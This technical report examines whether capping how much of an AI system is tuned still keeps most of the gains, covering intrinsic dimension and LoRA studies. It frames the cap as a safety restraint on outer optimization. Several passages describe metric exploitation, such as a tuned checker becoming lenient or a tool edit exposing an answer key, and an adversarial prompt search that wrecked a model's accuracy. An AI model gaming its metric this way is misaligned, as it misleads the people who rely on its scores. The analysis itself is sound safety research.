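# Whether low-capacity tuning captures most of the gains from optimizing AI systems

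## What is tuned, what a cap would limit, and how to measure its cost

Low-capacity tuning means improving an AI system by adjusting only a small part of it. Developers rarely use a large language model exactly as it is after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They adjust the system to improve a score, such as the percentage of questions it answers correctly. They may adjust all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They may also adjust much less, such as a small add-on to the weights, a few vectors, or just the prompt, the text the model receives with each task. How much of the improvement remains when the adjustable part is very small is an empirical question. The answer matters for safety as well as cost, because a fixed limit on that part is one way to restrain automatic tuning.

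### A pipeline and its adjustable parts

Much of this tuning acts on pipelines, which are AI systems built from several model calls, prompts, tools and ordinary code. For example, a pipeline might answer employees' questions from a company archive. The first call to a language model turns the question into a search query, and a search engine returns documents. A second call drafts an answer from them, and a third checks whether the documents support the draft. Ordinary code then releases the answer or sends the draft back. All three calls may go to the same model, with only the prompts giving them different roles.

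Developers used to write such prompts by hand. *DSPy* (2023) describes these prompts as typically long strings of instructions and demonstrations (worked examples placed in the prompt) found by trial and error, and it introduced a compiler that generates them automatically. This is a form of outer optimization, in which a program changes something in the system, runs the whole system, scores the result and keeps the changes that helped. It is called "outer" to distinguish it from the training that produced the underlying model.

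Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write the problem down in a form that covers prompts and weights together. Call the pipeline $\Phi$, its prompts $\Pi$ and its model weights $\Theta$. A task $x$ comes with grading material $m$, such as a correct answer or a set of tests, and a metric $\mu$ turns the output into a score between 0 and 1. The optimizer looks for

$$\langle \Pi^*,\Theta^*\rangle=\arg\max_{\Pi,\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),m)\big],$$

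the prompts and weights with the highest expected score over tasks of the given kind. Their own optimizer, also called GEPA, leaves the weights alone and rewrites instructions. In a pipeline that searches twice before answering, it began with a one-line prompt for the second search and ended with a page of advice. One piece of that advice covers a first document that gives the population of a small parish when the question concerns the wider region: the next query should then name the region.

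Optimization can change more than prompts and weights. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey, separates methods that keep a pipeline's structure fixed from methods that may also add, remove or reconnect steps. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests optimizers with even more freedom. Each is a language model that edits another system's harness, meaning its prompts, tools, control flow, memory and orchestration code, and it may add or delete whole files.

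These changes differ enormously in size. The figures below are calculated for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, an internal width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes).

| What the optimizer changes | Independent quantities | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which 4 of 100 demonstrations to show | 4 choices | 22 |
| A 300-token instruction for one step | 300 tokens | 5,200 |
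| One vector added inside the model | 4,096 numbers | 66,000 |
| A rank-8 adapter on 100 weight matrices | 6.6 million numbers | 105 million |
| Every weight | 8 billion numbers | 128 billion |

The adapter in the fourth row is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a trainable product of two thin matrices added to a frozen weight matrix. Its rank is the inner dimension the two thin matrices share. For a square weight matrix 4,096 wide, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, while full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change, adjusts 16.8 million. The number of bits grows almost six-billion-fold from the top of the table to the bottom.

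### How the tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. For the archive pipeline, a developer would collect good drafts and adjust the weights to make each next token in them more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this per-token imitation with reinforcement learning, which works on whole responses and can also show the model which responses to avoid.

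Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs no example drafts. An automatic check scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and its method uses such a check in place of the learned model of people's preferences used in earlier training on human feedback. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO does not need the second network that older algorithms use to predict the expected reward.

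This report measures tuning effort in rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by the system at a task, run to obtain a score. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) uses the same unit for single prompts and for pipelines, so one pass through the archive pipeline is one rollout even though it takes at least three model calls. Prompt optimizers, which search over instructions, demonstrations or both, use rollouts, as does reinforcement learning.

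Because rollouts are expensive, experimenters usually set a budget for them. Ursekar's group allowed 100 evaluation calls on each of two sets of cases and at most four full passes over each set. Such a budget shortens the search but does not restrict what it may produce, so an optimizer can still replace the entire codebase with its first edit. A cap instead sets a fixed upper limit on the tuned degrees of freedom (the independent quantities that an optimizer may change) or on the bits needed to write them down.

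### Why anyone would want a cap

People usually tune few parameters to save money. Agrawal's group, for example, used low-rank adapters for their main GRPO runs because adapters are cheap. The safety reason comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single rational agent with goals in the world. Drexler proposed instead a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, that together could do whatever a general intelligence could do. However capable a translation service becomes, it has no goal beyond translating the text it is given. Dividing the work into services also lets people intervene by testing each service on its own task and controlling what information passes between services.

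Drexler warned of two problems that weaken this picture. First, coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he left the conditions for avoiding this to further study. Second, end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a whole system at once from a reward, tends to produce black boxes whose inner parts do not correspond to recognizable tasks. He expected the method to stay confined to focused components, because it is hard to train one undifferentiated system to do diverse tasks well.

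Outer optimization brings the two warnings together. Suppose the company tunes its archive pipeline on how helpful employees rate the answers. The checker is meant to catch unsupported statements, but the rating doesn't measure whether it does. If a lenient checker raises ratings, tuning will make the checker lenient. If documents that agree with the person asking raise ratings, tuning will shift the search queries towards those documents. The steps are then all tuned to raise the rating, and the pipeline starts to resemble a single system that pursues an outcome. With a helpfulness rating, the damage is modest. Drexler's example of a dangerous objective is the flow of money into chosen accounts. A system trained on it, with full access to the internet, might profit by betting that a share price will fall and then crashing a power grid.

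One possible restraint is to let the outer optimizer change very little. A choice of demonstrations that can be specified in 22 bits seems to leave little room for a strategy that spans three steps, whereas billions of trainable weights leave plenty.

Drexler argues against that intuition. Optimizing a race car harder for racing will not enable it to carry a busload of passengers. Off-task abilities use resources, so strong optimization for a bounded task should remove them and make the system safer. This argument holds only if the objective is limited in time and scope and penalizes resource use and side effects. A helpfulness rating alone does none of this, so the argument gives little reassurance about outer optimization as people commonly practise it.

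A harder problem for the cap is that pipelines no longer look the way Drexler expected. He could assume that a vision system would reliably be unable to prove theorems. When one broadly pretrained model performs every step, every step already has most of the skills, and a short prompt may be enough to bring them out. A cap on tuning limits how many edits separate the tuned system from the untuned one, but it doesn't remove any ability the untuned system already has.

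### The share of the gain

To price a cap one needs three scores on fresh cases, meaning cases that the optimizer did not use: the untuned system's, the capped system's and the uncapped system's. The share of the gain is

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{capped}-\text{untuned}}{\text{uncapped}-\text{untuned}}.$$

If the archive pipeline answers 60% of questions correctly before tuning, 72% after capped tuning and 75% after uncapped tuning, then capped tuning achieves 80% of the uncapped gain (12 of 15 percentage points).

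"90% of full performance" is a much easier standard to meet, although it sounds stricter. Full performance in the example is 75, and 90% of that is 67.5, which the pipeline reaches with half of the gain. The capped score of 72 is already 96% of full performance. If the untuned system starts at a fraction $b$ of the uncapped score, a share $s$ of the gain yields $b+s(1-b)$ of full performance. The 90% target therefore requires half of the gain at $b=0.8$ and no tuning at $b=0.9$. Strong pretrained models often start with high scores, so a ratio of raw scores can make almost any restriction look harmless.

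Ursekar's group report a third quantity, normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the headroom, the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. In the toy pipeline, it would be 12/40, or 0.30, with the cap and 15/40, or 0.375, without it. Even unrestricted editing can leave much room for improvement. The best configuration in their tests, with Claude Opus 5 as optimizer, captured 63% of the headroom on the OfficeQA benchmark and 29% on Terminal-Bench. When two systems start from the same score, the headroom cancels, so the capped gain is again 80% of the uncapped gain (0.30/0.375).

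The share becomes erratic when the uncapped gain is small. If the capped gain is 2 points and the uncapped gain is 3, an error of one point in the capped score can move the share from 67% to 33% or 100%. Errors of that order are common. After scoring the same candidates twice, Ursekar and colleagues treated differences in normalized gain below 0.035 to 0.066, depending on the task, as unresolved. The share also depends on how well someone ran the uncapped method. A badly tuned full fine-tuning run makes every cap appear to lose less of the gain than it does, and it can push the share above 100%.

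### Number, bits and behavioural distance

"Small" can mean three things, and a cap on one does not necessarily limit the others. The simplest is the number of tuned quantities. They are easy to count, but the count can mislead because some quantities hold more information than others. For example, the vector of 4,096 numbers in the table takes about 66,000 bits at 16 bits each. If each entry could only be plus or minus one, the vector would still have 4,096 entries but would take only 4,096 bits.

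Bits are therefore the better measure of how much information the optimizer has added. The description length of a change is the number of bits needed to specify it, given the untuned system and a code fixed in advance. Formal guarantees that a tuned score will hold up on fresh cases are based on this length. Limiting it takes some care. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that one "edit" can replace a large block of text, and that a limit per round doesn't limit the total, since many small accepted edits add up.

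Behavioural distance is how far the system's distribution of outputs has moved from that of the untuned system. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a tuned distribution $P$ and an untuned distribution $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

If the checker approved a draft half the time before tuning and approves it 90% of the time afterwards, the KL divergence on that draft is 0.53 bits. Either one added sentence in the checker's prompt or an update to all 8 billion weights could cause this shift. Wahi therefore separates constraints on the artifact, such as tokens, edits or examples, from constraints on behaviour, and notes that a limit on prompt length does not usefully bound KL divergence.

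A small edit to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Agrawal and colleagues used their prompt optimizer in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that lower a model's accuracy. The resulting prompt kept the task and the required answer format but added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On 30 competition mathematics problems, with five runs each, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with a literal copy of the format's placeholder, so the model failed more at reporting answers than at mathematics. Few edits of that size would do as much damage, and finding this one took a search, but an outer optimizer also works by searching.

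All three measures work poorly for changes to tools. A single line of code can give the pipeline access to a file system, and in Wahi's example the main effect may be to expose an answer key. A cap that counts only words or weights would allow such a small edit, even though it changes the environment in which the system acts. A workable cap on harness editing would need a separate rule for permissions.

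The first question is how much improvement developers would lose under a cap, because competing developers will not keep a restraint that takes away half of their gains. The cap's protective value is worth working out only if a tight cap preserves most of the improvement. The dangers of tuning include overfitting to the tuning cases and metric exploitation, which means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. A limit on bits addresses overfitting much more directly than it addresses metric exploitation.

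## Intrinsic dimension: fine-tuning inside a small random subspace

A tight limit on tuning capacity can preserve most of the gains only if adjusting a few numbers is enough to reach good settings of the system. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) introduced a way to test this for neural networks. The test restricts training to a random subspace, a flat slice through the space of all possible weights, and increases the number of dimensions until training succeeds. The number of dimensions needed is the estimate of the problem's intrinsic dimension.

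Li and colleagues give a toy example with 1,000 adjustable numbers. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are only ten conditions, so from any solution you can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 1,000 − 990 = 10. When they searched random subspaces of increasing size, they first found solutions at ten dimensions.

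### Training only d numbers

For a real network nobody can count the conditions, so the dimension has to come from experiment. For a network with $D$ weights, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the starting weights, $\theta_0$.
2. Draw a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, scale each column to length one, and freeze the matrix too.
3. Train only a list of $d$ numbers, $\theta_d$, which starts at zero. The network runs with the weights $\theta=\theta_0+P\theta_d$.
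4. Repeat with larger $d$ until the score reaches 90% of what ordinary training of all the weights achieves. That value of $d$ is d90.

Each trained number moves the network along one random direction, which changes all $D$ weights slightly. The method therefore limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can move, but not how many weights change or how far they move. The trained network also has a short description, because anyone with the random seeds behind $\theta_0$ and $P$ can rebuild it from $d$ numbers.

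On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights reached the 90% mark with about 750 trained numbers. LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,426 weights, needed 290. Network size had little effect on d90, which varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 fully connected networks whose weight counts varied by a factor of 24. Whether there was a rule to learn mattered much more. When Li and colleagues gave the digits random labels, so that the network could only memorize 50,000 arbitrary answers, a network that had needed about 750 dimensions for the true labels needed 190,000.

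Random subspaces did much worse on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. A network with 1.25 million weights scored 55.5% after ordinary training but 34.3% when only 500,000 dimensions were trained. Here, limiting the trained dimensions to 40% of the number of weights lost more than a third of the gain.

### From image networks to language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used pretrained language models as the starting point $\theta_0$ in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The size of the matrix $P$ was a practical obstacle. For RoBERTa-Large, a text model with about 355 million weights, storing $P$ with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes.

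The Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already used for their larger networks, approximates multiplying by a random matrix without storing one. It randomly flips the signs of the $d$ trained numbers, then mixes them by a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions (a Hadamard matrix), so every output depends on every input. Next it shuffles the results, multiplies each by its own random number, and mixes them again. One pass gives about $d$ outputs, so the transform repeats with new random draws until it has one output for every weight. All the draws stay fixed during training. Memory grows with $D$ instead of $D$ times $d$, and computing time grows with $D\log d$.

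The Fastfood shortcut seems to affect the measurement little. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) compared it with dense random matrices in a control experiment on a network that predicts how strongly materials resist compression. Average performance recovered similarly with both methods, and came within 10% of the target by the time $d$ reached 10% of the weights.

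Aghajanyan and colleagues added a variant with per-layer scaling, because some layers may matter more than others for a given task. In a model with $m$ layers, they set aside $m$ of the $d$ trained numbers as multipliers $\lambda_i$, one for each layer:

$$\theta_i=\theta_{0,i}+\lambda_i\,\big[P\,\theta_{d-m}\big]_i.$$

Training adjusts the multipliers together with the other values, so it can concentrate the change in the most useful layers while the total number of trained values stays at $d$.

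They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models that developers fine-tune to classify text, on two yes-or-no tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it does the same for pairs of questions. For each model and task they ran 100 trainings with $d$ between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. The randomly initialized classifier added on top of the model was also trained inside the subspace, so $d$ is the total number of trainable parameters. The table gives d90 with per-layer scaling and with the plain projection.

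| Model | MRPC, scaled | MRPC, plain | QQP, scaled | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take 6,624 bits, which is close to the 5,200 bits of a 300-token instruction. Describing how this fine-tuned model differs from the original therefore takes about as many bits as a prompt of that length.

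Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell throughout pretraining, even though pretraining never used data from those tasks. Easy tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, had a lower d90 than hard ones at every stage.

Larger models also tended to need fewer dimensions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Training a matched series of models was too expensive, so the comparison used published models that differ in pretraining as well as size. BERT-Large is an exception in the table, needing more dimensions than BERT-Base on MRPC with the plain projection. The group also used this framework to derive a bound on overfitting that depends on $d$ and not on model size.

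### How much of the gain d90 stands for

Aghajanyan and colleagues say that fine-tuning in the small subspace is as effective as fine-tuning the full set of weights. Their measurements support a weaker claim, because d90 requires 90% of full performance, not 90% of the gain.

In the paper's example, full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, which puts the cutoff at 76.5%. Suppose that 68% of the test pairs have the same answer, so a classifier that always gives this answer scores 68%. Full fine-tuning then gains 17 points over guessing, and reaching the cutoff takes 8.5, so d90 is the dimension needed for half of the gain. The guessing score is the baseline here because a freshly initialized classifier has no meaningful score. For a full fine-tuning score $F$ and a guessing score $c$, the share of the gain reached at the cutoff is $(0.9F-c)/(F-c)$.

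| Case | Full score | Guessing | Cutoff | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal classes | 99% | 10% | 89.1% | 89% |
| Ten equal classes | 58% | 10% | 52.2% | 88% |
| Two equal classes | 90% | 50% | 81.0% | 78% |
| Two classes, 68 to 32 | 90% | 68% | 81.0% | 59% |
| Two classes, 68 to 32 | 85% | 68% | 76.5% | 50% |
| Two classes, 68 to 32 | 80% | 68% | 72.0% | 33% |
| Two classes, 68 to 32 | 75% | 68% | 67.5% | none needed |

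The top two rows use roughly the full scores that Li and colleagues report for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With ten classes the correction is small, so their image results change little. For reinforcement learning, they shifted the rewards so that the lowest possible reward was zero, which removes much of the same distortion. They made no such correction for accuracy, and later work applied the method to two-class tasks, where the correction matters most.

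MRPC and QQP are both two-way tasks, so always guessing the more common answer scores at least 50%. Even if full fine-tuning scored 100%, the cutoff would therefore represent at most 80% of the gain over guessing, and any imbalance between the answers lowers that figure. The table of dimensions doesn't include full fine-tuning scores or class frequencies, so the exact shares of the gain at 207 and 774 dimensions can't be calculated from it. In the 85% example, requiring 90% of the gain would raise the cutoff from 76.5% to 83.3%.

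This flaw does not explain the fall in d90 during pretraining, because the 90% rule requires a larger share of the gain as the full score rises. In the table, that share grows from 33% at a full score of 80% to 59% at a full score of 90%. Later checkpoints reached this stricter threshold with fewer dimensions, so the trend in d90 is more trustworthy than the individual values.

The part of the gain that d90 leaves out may also require the most dimensions. Li and colleagues originally wanted to measure the dimension needed for full performance, but it varied too much between measurements and could be nearly as high as $D$ when the baseline was very well tuned. Their CIFAR-10 results show how sharply the required dimension can rise with the target score. A 20-layer residual network (ResNet) needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of the score of LeNet, a weaker network, but 20,000 to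 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher score.

### Why there is a threshold

*How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) trained small image networks in random subspaces, up to ten times at each dimension $d$, and recorded how often a run reached a given training loss. This success rate jumped from near zero to near one over a narrow range of $d$.

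Elementary geometry explains most of this. In three dimensions, a random line almost surely crosses an infinite plane but misses another infinite line, because two randomly placed flat objects generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least three. Likewise, in $D$ dimensions, a random slice with $d$ dimensions almost surely meets a flat set of solutions with $s$ dimensions if $d+s$ is at least $D$.

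The good settings of a neural network do not form a flat set, so Larsen and colleagues needed a substitute for $s$. They imagine a sphere around the starting weights $w_0$ and project the set $S$ of good settings onto it, much as a planetarium projects stars onto its dome. The size of the resulting patch is its Gaussian width,

$$w=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_g\,\sup_{x,y}\,\langle g,\,x-y\rangle,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are points in the patch and $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The formula averages how far the patch extends in random directions. The squared width, which they call the local angular dimension $d_{\text{local}}$, plays the role of $s$, so the threshold is

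$$d^*=D-d_{\text{local}}(S,w_0).$$

A stricter loss target shrinks the set of good settings and raises the threshold, while a better starting point makes the set appear larger from that point and lowers the threshold. The paper compares this to looking in a random direction at the night sky, where a viewer closer to the moon is more likely to see it.

A bowl-shaped loss makes the formula more concrete. Let $R$ be the distance from the start to the bottom of the bowl, and let $r_i$ be how far one can move from the bottom along direction $i$ before the loss exceeds the target. Their approximation then gives an upper bound of

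$$d^*\lesssim\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{R^2}{R^2+r_i^2}.$$

A steep direction with $r_i=R/3$ adds 0.9 to the sum, and a shallow one with $r_i=3R$ adds 0.1. The threshold is thus roughly the number of steep directions, the ones in which the weights have to be right. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) showed that the threshold depends on the direction from the start to the solution as well as the distance. In artificial bowls with the same curvature and distance, varying that direction changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37.

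Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by training all the weights for up to 16 steps before restricting training to a random subspace. This initial training lowered the threshold for high accuracy targets. Pretraining also trains all the weights, but for far longer, which would explain why d90 falls as it proceeds, though these experiments did not include language models.

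Mathematicians have proven that a random subspace with fewer dimensions than the threshold almost always misses the good settings. Their proof that a subspace with more dimensions almost always hits them assumes that the projected set is convex, which there is no reason to expect of neural networks in general.

Even when a subspace contains a solution, training may fail to find it. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that learn to imitate another network, a case simple enough that bounds on the intrinsic dimension can be calculated. If the imitating network has $M$ hidden units and the original has $R$ hidden units and $n$ inputs, the intrinsic dimension lies between $R(n-2)+M$ and $R(n+1)+M$. With $n=10$, $R=20$ and $M=100$, that is 260 to 320 dimensions for a network with 1,200 weights. Training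 succeeded within the calculated range for 10 and 20 inputs. For 30 and 50 inputs, it needed more dimensions than the upper limit, even though smaller subspaces contained solutions. A measured d90 can therefore be too high, and a better training method might need fewer dimensions.

Better-chosen directions can reduce the number of dimensions needed much further. Larsen and colleagues first trained a network without restrictions, took the main directions of its path through weight space, and then retrained it using only those directions. Between 20 and 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy. But the directions themselves contain much of what the full training run learned, so training only 60 numbers this way isn't really low-capacity tuning. A cap on trained numbers therefore also needs a rule that the directions come from a random seed or another source fixed before tuning starts.

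### Recent measurements

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the random-subspace experiment on bert-tiny, a small pretrained language model, fine-tuning it to tell positive from negative film reviews. They kept its word embeddings frozen, which left 413,314 weights to tune. Half of the runs reached the target training loss in subspaces of about 1,800 to 2,600 dimensions, or 0.43% to 0.62% of the number of weights. For two small image networks trained from scratch, the corresponding share was 14% to 32%.

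Another result from the same experiments is evidence against pretraining as the explanation for the difference. A vision transformer with 1.8 million weights, also trained from scratch, needed only 0.02% to 0.18%. However, its target was probably too easy, since the full-parameter run used as the reference improved substantially when the group retrained it with a better-matched procedure. Cheng and colleagues warn against applying the bert-tiny result to large language models.

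In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured a related quantity for generative models. Because training in random subspaces is difficult in larger models, they used low-rank adapters, which earlier work on intrinsic dimension had helped inspire. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and looked for the smallest adapter that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. Their results count adapter parameters, so they are not comparable with d90. They are also unrelated to the intrinsic dimension in *Less is More* (2025), which describes the geometry of a model's internal representations.

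The problems stayed the same, but the solutions in the training data came in 14 formats. When each solution was a short program for an interpreter to run, 1.49 million parameters were enough. Explanations of one or two sentences required 3.92 million, and terse equations required 533 million. Bare answers required 5.2 billion. This is more than the number of weights in the model because a full-rank adapter stores each change as a product of two full-sized matrices. Wrong solutions also raised the requirement, from 3.92 million to 2.7 billion when half of the short explanations led to wrong answers.

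The pattern resembles the MNIST experiment with random labels. A model trained on bare answers scored only 15% on new GSM8K problems, so it must have memorized a good deal to reach 63% on the training problems. Across the 14 formats, those that needed fewer parameters generally produced higher accuracy on new problems (rank correlation 0.93).

These results cannot confirm that larger models need fewer tuned parameters. With program solutions, the 1-billion-weight Gemma-3 needed 1.03 million tuned parameters, fewer than the larger model, but its target was only 24.3%.

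The training data matter as much as the model when setting a cap on adapter parameters. With a cap of 4 million, a developer who trains on short, correct explanations would reach the 63% target, but one who trains the same model on the same problems with only bare answers would fall far short.

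## Low-rank adapters in supervised fine-tuning

The random-subspace experiments left the choice of directions to chance. Low-rank adapters let training choose the directions, and they have become the leading way to tune a large model without changing all of its weights. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, the tuned model uses

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, then $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The developer sets the rank $r$ and the scaling constant $\alpha$ before training, which changes only $A$ and $B$.

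At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. The row measures how strongly one pattern is present in the matrix's input, and the column adds another pattern to the output in proportion to that strength. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with a model identical to the untuned one.

| Tuned part of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Trained numbers | Relative to the full matrix |
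|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| Whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Adapters usually cover many matrices at once, so even a rank-1 adapter can have millions of trained weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter on every layer has about 3 million trained weights and a rank-256 adapter has 700 million.

### When adapters keep up

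In *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, John Schulman and his co-workers at Thinking Machines Lab tested when an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning. They compared ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The training data came from Tulu3, for following instructions, and OpenThoughts3, for long worked reasoning, and each run went through its data once. For every rank they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They compared the runs by loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

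High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept improving, but more slowly, as one would expect if the adapter was running out of capacity.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) directly measured how much of full fine-tuning's gain a low-rank adapter keeps. They work at Baseten, a company that tunes and runs models for customers. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning matched or beat a rank-64 adapter in all 72 comparisons, but the adapter kept a median of 98% of the improvement in loss while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. Halving the rank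 to 32 made almost no difference on the two tasks where they tried it. Within a task, lower loss went with better judged quality, but the strength of the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.88, so loss is an imperfect measure of quality.

Adapters also score slightly lower on tests. According to the review of earlier work in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), some studies reporting exact parity used the same data to choose the best checkpoint and to calculate the final score. Under a stricter procedure with 10 to 20 repeated runs, adapters trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

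Low-rank adapters sometimes need more training steps than full fine-tuning to reach the same final performance. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small Qwen3 model reached the same level of a reasoning task with a rank-8 adapter as with full fine-tuning, but took 1.56 times as many steps. At rank 64, it took 1.13 times as many. Each step takes less computation with an adapter because training skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so total computation was slightly lower than with full fine-tuning at both ranks. These were single runs, so the ratios are rough.

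### Settings that make adapters look worse

Adapters need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The best rate was about ten times as high in Schulman's experiments, and a fit to 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. O'Neill's group found a factor of about 33 on their customers' tasks. A developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate will undertrain the adapter and may wrongly conclude that it is too small. This mistake explains some earlier reports that adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning.

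The learning rate also accounts for many claimed improvements to LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) retested nine modified versions alongside the original in *Learning Rate Matters*. Each version worked best in its own range of rates, and once they tuned the rate for each, the best scores were all within 1–2% of each other.

An adapter's performance also depends on which matrices it modifies. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text. Schulman's team got much better results from adapting the multilayer perceptron (MLP) matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of a model's weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million. Adapting both sets of matrices was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone.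 A cap on only the number of parameters could therefore reduce performance a little or a lot, depending on where the developer places them.

Large batches are a third problem, and a higher rank doesn't fix it. The batch size is the number of examples that training averages over before each update. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap in loss between adapters and full fine-tuning widened as the batch grew, by about the same amount at every rank. Thinking Machines Lab suspects this happens because the product $BA$ is harder to optimize than a single matrix. In practice, this problem is avoidable because both methods did best with small batches.

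*LoFT* (2025) addresses the optimization problem by changing the training updates so that each low-rank step imitates the step full fine-tuning would take. In a test where the goal was to reproduce a random low-rank matrix, LoFT closely matched full fine-tuning when the adapter had the right rank. Ordinary LoRA did worse, but the test used a step size tuned for full fine-tuning throughout, which puts an ordinary adapter at a disadvantage. Better optimization also doesn't raise the adapter's rank, so LoFT has the same limit as any other adapter if the task needs a higher-rank change.

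### What happens with billions of tokens

The strongest evidence that limiting an adapter's capacity can substantially reduce the gains from tuning comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama-2-7B in two ways. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction fine-tuning, they used about 100 million tokens of questions with worked answers, often repeated several times.

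The mathematics test was GSM8K, the set of school maths problems used in the intrinsic-dimension experiments. The untuned model scored 14.5%, so we can calculate the share of the gain. The table gives the scores after training on 20 billion tokens of web pages and the best score from training on the worked answers.

| Tuned part | Web pages: score | Share of the gain | Worked answers: score | Share of the gain |
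|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 15.8% | 9% | 58.0% | 88% |
| Rank 64 | 16.3% | 12% | 62.4% | 96% |
| Rank 256 | 20.2% | 39% | 63.4% | 98% |
| All weights | 29.3% | 100% | 64.2% | 100% |

With the same model and test, rank-16 adapters kept 88% of the gain in one training task and 9% in the other, which used web pages. The 9% is only 1.3 points, and with 1,319 test problems each score has a standard error of about one point, so the second adapter may have learned nothing measurable from the web pages.

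Code followed the same pattern. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, while rank-256 adapters solved 22.4% and rank-16 adapters 16.2%. Full fine-tuning had already reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens, so rank 256 needed roughly five times as much training data to reach a similar score. Instruction fine-tuning on code also needed a high rank to match full fine-tuning. After four passes through 73 million tokens, rank 16 scored 35.8%, rank 64 scored 41.7% and rank 256 scored 49.8%, which equaled the best result from full fine-tuning.

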